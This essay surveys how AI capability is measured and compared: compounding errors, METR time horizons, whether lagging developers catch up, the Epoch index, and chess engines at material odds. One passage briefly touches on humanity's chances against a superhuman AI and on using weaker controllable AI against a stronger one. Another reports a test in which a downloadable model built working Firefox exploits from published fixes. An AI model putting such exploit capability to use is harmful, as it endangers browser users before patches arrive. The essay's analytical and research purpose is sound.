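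Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when the earlier answers were all correct, presumably because the record was long. It dropped further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this effect "self-conditioning", meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its own earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record well but still showed self-conditioning.

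"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In the last experiment, the models received many words in a single turn. The longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these results would imply an accuracy per step of 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points, which would be hard to detect with an ordinary test, would then correspond to a fivefold difference in task length.

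These numbers come from an artificial task. A model can add up parts of a list separately, so the steps within one turn need not depend on each other. The scoring also treated any mistake as complete failure, which suits a running total better than office work. Sinha and colleagues regard success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world projects.

### Are errors independent in realistic tasks?

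Time horizons at different success rates can be used to test the formula on software tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord supposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of it.

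Observed 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the observed one was 27 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Some of the discrepancy for Opus 4.5 may be noise. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's original data had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. The figures also predate the correction of a modelling mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But even if the 50% horizon alone fell by 20%, the ratio would rise only to about 12%.

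Newer fits show that Opus 4.5 is an extreme case of a common pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to both of METR's public datasets. In the original dataset, GPT-5's estimated 80% horizon was about 29% of its 50% horizon, and the ratio for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was about 27%. Both are close to the half-life prediction. In the larger 2026 dataset, the ratio was a quarter or less for 19 of 20 models.

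One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale and k describes how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the finding and withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

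A k of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon, which is in line with many of METR's results. The ratio for Opus 4.5 requires a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of k for that model was similar to those for other AI agents. Ord could not explain the mismatch and suspected there was too little data on any single model.

Another explanation, which Ord's original paper mentioned in a footnote, is that some tasks may be much easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest, with constant risk within every task, as Ord first assumed. Averaged over all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 15%. On the average curve, the risk appears to fall over time because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks by the later hours.

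Zhao proves that we cannot distinguish these explanations using the usual curves, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If the risk is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a comparable two-hour task. By the same reasoning, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that it was only about 2.4 times shorter. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together more often than a constant risk would imply.

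This is evidence against a falling risk, at least on Zhao's assumptions. None of the main estimates showed a clearly falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in the original dataset, the estimates suggested that risk rises with task length. But in the newer dataset, this result did not hold for any of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. That restriction excludes most of the long tasks, because only 5 of the 31 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) have measured times. Zhao also concedes in the preprint, much of which AI assistants derived and drafted, that a rising risk could simply mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

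A model with no chain of steps can also fit the data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent whose strength is its duration. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of h. This model fits about as well as the half-life model, so the decline in success on longer tasks is not enough to show that small errors are accumulating.

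Error correction makes the formula even less accurate. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only a tenth remain, and it can complete a chain ten times as long with the same accuracy at each step. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. Humans may be even better at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at around 12 hours, where a constant risk of failure predicts about 6%. But the human results combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

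These disagreements matter most for work that requires high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the observed results about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth of METR's. According to Zhao's summary of Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 80% horizon can also change by about a factor of ten depending on how one treats variation in task difficulty. We can be fairly confident that greater accuracy lets an agent complete longer tasks, but not about how long a task it could complete 99 times out of 100.

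### Do developers with less money catch up?

A gain in accuracy may be worth paying for only if rivals cannot soon get the same gain more cheaply. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that in AI, rivals usually can. It compares a leading developer that multiplies its training spending by about 3.6 each year with one that never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the small developer's effective computing power still grows almost fourfold a year.

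They measured performance by training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls with effective computing, C, according to

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

where A and α are constants and L₀ is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. Both developers approach the same floor, so the gap between them first widens and then closes. With the paper's main assumptions, it peaks a little over three years after the small budget was last enough to train the best model in the world. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that money might not give any developer a lasting lead.

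Their data only partly supported this. The best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (word fragments) had been catching up with the best models at any price, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. They also found that if a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leading developer keeps its advantage longer. They made an exception for adversarial settings such as competitive games, where a very small difference may decide who wins.

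A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues argued in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the conclusion depends on how we measure performance. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective computing, and assume that it changes smoothly and never falls as C rises. Two developers start with the same amount, C₀. One multiplies it by a each year and the other by b, where b > a > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call the metric "meek" if

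P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every choice of a, b and C₀. If it fails this test, the metric is "mighty". The gap on a mighty metric need not keep growing, but it doesn't always disappear.

Their first theorem is that every bounded metric is meek, meaning that the difference between two developers' scores shrinks toward zero. This happens because both scores keep rising toward the same limit and neither can pass the maximum. The theorem applies to accuracy, percentage scores on tests, and the win rate against a fixed opponent.

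An unbounded metric P is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is computing. (The theorem also requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.) If P = log C, the gap is t × (log b − log a), which grows without limit. If P = log log C, the gap settles at log(log b / log a), a positive constant. If P grows more slowly still, the gap closes. Raising computing from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ operations adds only 0.69 to log log C. The unbounded measures in common use grow much faster than this. Elo ratings in games rise with log C until play is nearly perfect, and time horizons appear to rise as a power of C.

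Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so in time a cheap model will serve her almost as well as the most expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can complete with a tolerable failure rate. He will keep benefiting from the more expensive model because the length of a task has no maximum.

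The paper's stylised projection starts both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and doubles the leader's time horizon every seven months. The table gives values calculated from its published constants.

| | Early 2028 | Early 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's 50% time horizon | 30 hours | 11,000 hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's 50% time horizon | 2.3 hours | 59 hours |
| Leading developer's success rate on 4-hour tasks | 85% | 99.9% |
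| Fixed-budget developer's success rate on 4-hour tasks | 38% | 91% |

On four-hour tasks, the leader's advantage peaks at about 47 percentage points in early 2028 and falls to about 9 points by early 2033. Over the same five years, the ratio of the two models' time horizons rises from 13 to about 190. Fogelson and colleagues do not offer these numbers as a forecast, but the numbers show how both engineers could be right about the same pair of models.

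The paper explains the link between accuracy and task length with the chained-steps formula. Task length is roughly proportional to 1/e, where e is the error rate, and e falls as a power of computing, so task length can keep growing even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Under standard scaling laws, however, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At the growth rates used in the projection, that would lengthen time horizons by less than 50% a year, but METR's seven-month doubling time implies that they more than tripled each year. The errors that end a software task must therefore have fallen much faster than errors in predicting text, or agents must have become better at recovering from them.

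Fogelson and colleagues state several limits to their results. The theorems concern the distant future, and a gap on a meek metric can grow for years before it shrinks. They assume that the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially (a power law would also suffice), which will happen only if revenue keeps up. They also assume that both developers share all progress in hardware and algorithms. Trade secrets would delay convergence but not prevent it, as long as some progress is shared. They did not model a developer that outspends its rivals on both training and running its models. The theorems also cannot determine which metric matches what people value in a given field, and the policy implications depend on that choice. For example, restricting a rival's access to computing hardware would produce a lasting gap on a mighty metric but only a delay on a meek one.

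### Where reward goes by rank

The framework also leaves out what Fogelson and colleagues call positional metrics, where the reward depends on who comes first, as when a government contract goes to the best-scoring model. One developer's result then depends on everyone else's computing as well as its own, so P(C) cannot describe it. The leader might win every such contract even when the underlying metric is bounded, because its lead shrinks but never reaches zero.

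Chance makes this result less extreme. If two systems have almost the same accuracy, each will win a short test about half the time, so the test will often rank them wrongly. The stronger competitor is more likely to win a longer contest. If there are no draws, a player with a 100-point Elo lead wins 64% of single games, about 90% of best-of-21 matches and more than 99% of best-of-101 matches.

In a contest for rank, the value of an improvement depends on how good the rival is. For the system at the start of this section, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increased its chance of winning the contract by 86 percentage points. A further rise to 99.99% would add only about 6 points. If its rival then reached 99.99% too, the system would lose most of that advantage. Neither competitor would be ahead, though the customer would have a better product.

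In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen identified two conditions under which markets can heavily reward small differences in talent, even without a formal prize for first place. First, customers must regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent. Most people, for example, would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saved 10% more lives. Second, one seller must be able to serve a large market at little additional cost. A singer who makes a recording does the same work whether a thousand people buy it or a million.

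Suppose every listener would pay $1 more to hear the best singer than to hear the second best. In a hall with 500 seats, her advantage is worth $500 a night. If she can sell recordings to a million listeners, it is worth $1 million, although she sings no better. Rosen quoted the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who had doubted that singers' earnings could rise much further while the reach of the human voice remained limited, a limit that recording and broadcasting later removed.

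Surgeons meet only the first of Rosen's conditions, because each can operate on only one patient at a time. The best surgeons earn more than their colleagues but can't take over the whole market. Differences in taste also protect weaker sellers, since listeners disagree about who sings best. An AI model is more like a recording, because a developer can run many copies of it. But each additional user requires more computing, and a cheaper model may be good enough for customers whose tasks only need to meet a fixed standard.

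Large rewards are poor evidence of a large lead in skill. A singer who earns a million dollars more than the runner-up may be only slightly better, and a newcomer slightly better than both could take most of her audience.

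## How can skill in different domains be put on one scale?

In July 2021 the best chess engine, Stockfish, had an Elo rating of 3547, which Thompson and colleagues put 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. With that lead, the engine would be expected to score about 98% of the points, or 46 for every one the human takes. To compare the size of this lead with an AI model's lead in mathematics, or a singer's lead over the runner-up, we need a unit that exists in more than one domain. The table applies five candidate units to the engine's lead.

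| Unit | What it needs | The engine's margin over the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the human distribution | Many people who do the same task | First place, by an undefined distance |
| Latent ability | Tests that link the two competitors | No value, because Stockfish only plays chess |
| Time | A steady trend, or tasks timed on people | 13 to 18 years of engine progress |
| Handicap | A contest, and a resource to take away | An even match with about 1/560 of the computing |
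| Money | Buyers and sellers | Close to zero |

### Position among humans

The most familiar unit is the share of people a performer beats. It works for any task that many people have attempted, but the result depends on which people we count. Someone who plays chess every week might be in the top tenth of all adults but the bottom tenth of tournament players.

Percentiles also can't measure differences in skill above the best human. Engines rated 2900 and 3547 would both rank above every human, although the second would score about 98% of the points against the first. We can go a little further by comparing an engine's lead with the differences between people. Stockfish's rating of 3547 was 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. A player 665 points below Carlsen's record would be rated 2217, which is roughly the level of a candidate master.

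A scale based on the range of human skill has a different length in each domain. Nearly all adults can copy a telephone number correctly, so a tiny improvement covers almost the whole human range, while in chess the range runs from beginners to Magnus Carlsen. People and machines also find different things hard. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A model can therefore be near the top of the human distribution on one test of reasoning and near the bottom on another.

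### A latent ability fitted across many tests

Psychologists who design exams have a similar problem when candidates sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, assumes that each person has an ability, θ, which nobody can observe directly, and that each question has a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

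where a describes how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If θ equals b, the chance is one half. If a is 1, a candidate one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a candidate two units above it 88% of the time. Setting a to ln(10)/400 turns this into the Elo formula.

The method can compare candidates who took different tests, as long as something connects the tests. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model Y scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. We can compare the two models only because both took the medium test. If all three tests have a slope of 1 and we set the medium test's difficulty at 0, then X has an ability of 0 and Y an ability of 1. The easy test has a difficulty of −2.2 and the hard test a difficulty of 2. The formula then predicts that X would score 12% on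 the hard test, which it never took.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to join 38 standard tests of AI models, known as benchmarks. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is its slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as above. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

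The fit doesn't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, because its predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Like Elo, it is an interval scale, so ratios between scores have no meaning and GPT-5 can't be called 66% more capable than GPT-4.

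Unlike most uses of item response theory, the fit uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. This lets the researchers include benchmarks with only published averages, but the result then depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

A larger assumption is that one number can describe a model. The formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the data, a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that the analyst named "Claudiness".

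### What a point on the Epoch index means

The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. For convenience, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models were 0.84 apart on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, so one index point is about 0.04 on that scale.

We can give a point more meaning by relating it to METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with capability, according to

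horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. The horizon therefore doubles whenever C rises by ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19, which is about 4.5 index points. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, of roughly 5 points per doubling when it launched the index.

Epoch AI says that a jump of 10 points should, in principle, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but the things we care about need not rise linearly with the index. The scores Epoch AI published with an earlier edition illustrate this. A dash means the data include no score.

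| Model | Index | School word problems (GSM8K) | Contest maths (OTIS Mock AIME) | Very hard maths (FrontierMath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The step from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 and the step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 are both about 14 points. Someone who wants help with school arithmetic gets most of the benefit from the first step, while someone preparing for a mathematics contest gains a great deal from the second and almost nothing from the first.

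By November 2026, newer models scored well above these on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so a model's place in the ranking can be quite uncertain.

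The overall index also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when Epoch rated Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who needed a model for programming would have chosen wrongly by picking the one with the higher overall index.

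A record index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Benchmarks mostly use well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, and few jobs consist only of such problems.

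Stockfish can't be placed on this scale because it can't answer questions in words, so no benchmark connects it with the other models. If we treat each maths test in the table above as an opponent, one index point was worth about 20 to 70 Elo points, depending on the test and the models. Converting chess ratings at those rates assumes that chess separates strong players from weak ones about as sharply as one of these tests does, which nothing in the data supports. Under that assumption, 665 Elo points would be roughly 10 to 32 index points, or between eight months and a little over two years of recent progress in AI. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

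### Time and handicaps

We can express a lead as the time a rival would need to reach the same level, which is a familiar measure and needs no fitted scale. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, while Ed Felten's figure was about 50. At those rates, the engine's margin over Carlsen equals 13 to 18 years of engine progress. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch index since September 2024, so the 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra equals about four months of progress.

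These conversions depend on whose rate of progress we use. Models that do not write out their reasoning gained 6 points a year over the same period, and at that pace the same 5 points would take ten months. The best human chess players are improving by far less than 38 points a year, so for them the delay may be permanent.

Task length is another way to measure skill in units of time, but it suits only tasks that get harder as they get longer. Chess is hard because of the opponent, not the length of the game, so a time horizon for Stockfish would mean little. For forecasters, the natural measure in time is a forecast lead. If one forecaster is as accurate three months ahead as another is one month ahead, she has a two-month lead. How long such a lead can get depends on how predictable the events are.

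A handicap measures skill by how much the stronger side can give up and still break even. The traditional handicap in chess is material odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, but an engine can also be handicapped by reducing its computing. Thompson and colleagues associated each tenfold increase in computing with 242 Elo points. At that rate, the engine's 665-point lead over the best human corresponds to a factor of 10^(665/242), or about 560. An engine that normally thinks for three minutes a move would therefore play level with the best human if it had only a third of a second. This figure is rough because the rate also reflects improvements in the programs' design.

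Handicaps need a contest that we can repeat and a resource that we can take away in small amounts. This rules out mathematics, which has no opponent, and elections, which nobody can rerun with different budgets. Handicaps from different domains are also hard to convert into one another, since a knight and a fraction of a second can be compared only by their effect on the result. But of the five units, the handicap most directly measures how many resources a lead in skill can replace. If a trader with superior judgement breaks even against a rival who has ten times her capital, we learn something about her power that we couldn't learn from any rating.

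### Money and who else has the skill

Money covers more domains than any other unit, because people pay for chess lessons, surgery, legal advice and software. But the price of a skill also depends on how scarce it is. In 2021 anyone could download Stockfish, the strongest chess player in history, and run it at home, so its skill had almost no market value.

Suppose instead that one professional had the only copy of the engine and could consult it in secret. She would score about 98% against the best human and could win every tournament she entered. If her opponents got the engine too, her expected score would fall to 50%, even though the engine would keep its 665-point lead over unaided humans. The power a skill gives someone depends on who else has it, as well as on how skilled they are.

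AI models show how quickly a scarce skill can become cheap. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's own index at about 15% of the cost per task. By then, a company whose business depended on having Astra's level of skill had lost most of that advantage, even if its own system was as good as before.

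If there is no upper limit to how much a skill can improve the outcomes people care about, cheaper models may never catch up with the best ones. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the few wealthy developers who have the best models may then be able to dictate the terms on which others use them.

A cheap skill can still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model used published security fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws they repair, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Such attacks work because a fix can take time to reach users. Defenders with access to the same model may still lose, because an attacker needs to act only once before the fix arrives. Spreading this skill creates more attackers, rather than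 cancelling everyone's advantage as it does in chess.

### Headroom and the rating of perfect play

All five units measure how far a performer is ahead of or behind someone else. Headroom is the gap between the best current performance and the best possible one, and it limits how far a lead can grow.

We can turn Felten's argument on the CITP blog, that perfect play limits how high a chess rating can go, into a formula for headroom. Let g be the share of games in which a player makes only optimal moves. Even if she loses all the others, her expected score against a perfect opponent is at least g/2. Turning the Elo formula around gives

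gap ≤ 400 log₁₀((2 − g)/g)

If she makes a mistake in half her games, g is 0.5 and the gap is at most 400 log₁₀(3), or 191 points, which Felten rounded to 200. If she makes a mistake in one game in ten, the gap is at most 35 points.

Felten assumed one mistake every hundred moves, spread evenly so that one of every two fifty-move games contains a mistake. If mistakes instead fall at random, some games contain several and more games contain none. About 61% of games (0.99⁵⁰) then have no mistake, and the limit falls to 145 points. The true gap could be smaller still, because a mistake does not always lose the game.

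This reasoning shows that a maximum rating exists, but not what it is. Felten took his estimate from the research of Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, which put perfect play at a rating of around 3600. Felten put Stockfish's rating in January 2018 at about 3400, and he expected growth to continue for only a couple of years before levelling off.

Stockfish's rating of 3547 in July 2021 is consistent with Regan's estimate of 3600 for perfect play. But the rating showed no sign of levelling off, having risen about 42 points a year since Felten wrote, close to the historical rate. If the estimate is right, Stockfish would already have scored 42% against a perfect player. At the same pace, engines would have reached 3600 before the end of 2022, so either progress slowed soon afterwards or the estimate was too low. A later rating above 3600 wouldn't by itself prove the estimate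 too low, because ratings from different pools of opponents can differ by a hundred points or more.

One of Felten's readers, an International Master in correspondence chess, doubted that engines were so close to perfection, since AlphaZero had just beaten them with a new style of play. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so he proposed having an engine play these positions without access to the solutions and counting its mistakes. The test would cover only endgames, but it would measure headroom there without any assumption about ratings.

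Regan estimated that the best human was 718 points below perfect play and 665 below Stockfish. The 53-point gap between Stockfish and perfect play would make almost no difference to a human opponent, who would score 2.1% against Stockfish and 1.6% against a perfect player. It might matter a good deal in a match between two engines.

The gap between a player and perfect play can be measured in Elo only if the player sometimes makes no mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a game without draws, a player's rating could rise indefinitely against a fixed opponent as its win rate approached 100%. Each tenfold drop in its loss rate, such as from 1% to 0.1%, would add about 400 points. Perfect play would still exist, but it could be immeasurably far above an opponent who always makes at least one losing mistake.

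### Chollet's conjecture about intelligence

In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, conjectured that intelligence in general has little room to increase. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He thought that smart people were close to the limit but not at it. Machines would also have greater speed and perfect memory, but he argued that people can mostly get these from external tools.

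Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an ideal reasoner can't extract what the data don't contain. He also quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think few real-world tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess does.

A machine can achieve far more than an expert even when the ratio of its skill to hers is capped. Suppose an expert extracts 80% of the useful information in a set of records. A machine can extract at most 25% more than she does from the same records. But a machine that is no better than she is may learn far more than she ever could if it reads a thousand times as many records.

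This is roughly Smith's reply. He gives three reasons why machines could bring huge productivity gains even if Chollet is right. One is replication, since the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while a company can build another data centre and run more agents in parallel.

The second is speed in handling data. Much industrial know-how consists of small tricks spread across many employees, and nobody could write them all down. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. He suggests that an AI system connected to sensors throughout a factory could learn these tricks, test small changes quickly, and help weaker firms catch up.

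The third is memory. Smith thinks there may be "cloud laws", regularities too complex for one person to grasp or explain to a colleague, which a machine could use because it can hold so much in memory at once. Language may be an example. Researchers never found simple laws that explain how people communicate, yet AI models write fluently.

Replication is the best supported of the three, because AI companies already run many copies of their models. The factory is plausible, but Smith cites no firm that has done it. His argument for cloud laws relies mainly on the example of language, and he accepts that other complex systems may be chaotic, in which case more memory would help only a little.

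Chess partly supports both men. Chess skill has an upper bound, as Chollet would expect, but the bound is far above the best human, and engines got close to it largely by examining more positions. A grandmaster can use an engine's speed as an external tool only by letting the engine choose her moves, and she would then play at a rating of 3547 without getting better at chess herself.

Chollet's comparison to a ball also depends on what the ball is for. Smith writes that if one of Zeiss's mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Chipmakers pay for that smoothness because their machines need it, though a bathroom mirror would not. Small imperfections in reasoning can matter in the same way when a long chain of steps must succeed or a rival is almost as good.

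Smith's three gains depend on how many copies of a machine someone can run and how much data those copies can reach. None of them requires the machine to be cleverer than a person, so a test of ability might miss all three. Two companies with the same model, and so the same benchmark scores, could differ in power by as much as their data centres do.

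## How large a material disadvantage can better play overcome?

Chess games at material odds, where the stronger player starts with pieces missing, can measure how much material a lead in skill makes up for. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39 points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap Stockfish 14 would need for him to beat it. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. With equal material, the Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million.

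| Stockfish plays without | Points missing | titotal's results | His win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 9 wins in 10 games | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins in 4 games | about 50% |
| Rook | 5 | 1 win in roughly 50 games | about 2% |
| Knight | 3 | Lost every game | 0% |

He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

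An extra rook was much harder for him to use than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and are mostly useful late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared a war between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a war hardly mattered, because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that he could beat a superior opponent if he had an extra queen. He concluded that for any level of intelligence there is some imbalance of resources it can't overcome. He also suggested that people working with a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

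The general conclusion is hard to dispute, since no player can win with a bare king. The experiment also seemed to show roughly where the limit lies, but that finding did not hold up.

### Engines trained to play at a disadvantage

Critics of the experiment pointed out that Stockfish's developers never prepared it for games it starts without a queen. It also chooses moves assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. When it is far behind, every move loses against perfect play, so its search does little to favor the move most likely to confuse an amateur.

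Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, have since built versions for odds play. They began with ordinary networks and a setting that assumes a weaker opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. Without its bishops, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses left by their absence. Training networks specifically on odds positions largely solved these problems.

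The odds versions also differ in avoiding exchanges, even when this makes their position objectively worse. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, explained in a forum thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Conversely, titotal's method was to seek exchanges when ahead in material.

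Stockfish and Leela are both far above every human in ordinary chess, but their results at queen odds differ widely. titotal's nine wins in ten put Stockfish's performance about 380 points below his own rating. His Lichess rating for slower games was 1600, so Stockfish performed near 1200 on that scale. The Leela developers estimated that their queen-odds bot performed at between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the human had. Even if the two scales don't match exactly, the missing queen lowered Stockfish's performance by many hundreds of points more than Leela's.

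### Results against masters

The table lists results that Kaufman and the Leela project published. Times are in minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move. Leela usually moved within a second or two, so longer games gave only the human more time to think.

| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Human's time | Human wins, draws, losses | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 6, 2, 2 | 70% |
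| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 1, 7, 6 | 32% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 2, 5, 1 | 56% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 0, 1, 8 | 6% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 1, 2, 13 | 12.5% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3+2 | 2, 5, 7 | 32% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3+2 | 9, 11, 39 | 25% |
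| Rook | 17 club players and masters, November 2025 | 90+30 | 5, 8, 18 | 29% |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 in bullet chess on Lichess | 1+0 | 58, 50, 338 | 19% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so their matches come close to a controlled comparison. Between the two matches, the developers replaced Leela's ordinary network with a specialised one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate results for the 3+2 games, in which Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%. Leela's results therefore improved by about 430 Elo points in nine months, though this estimate rests on only 16 games.

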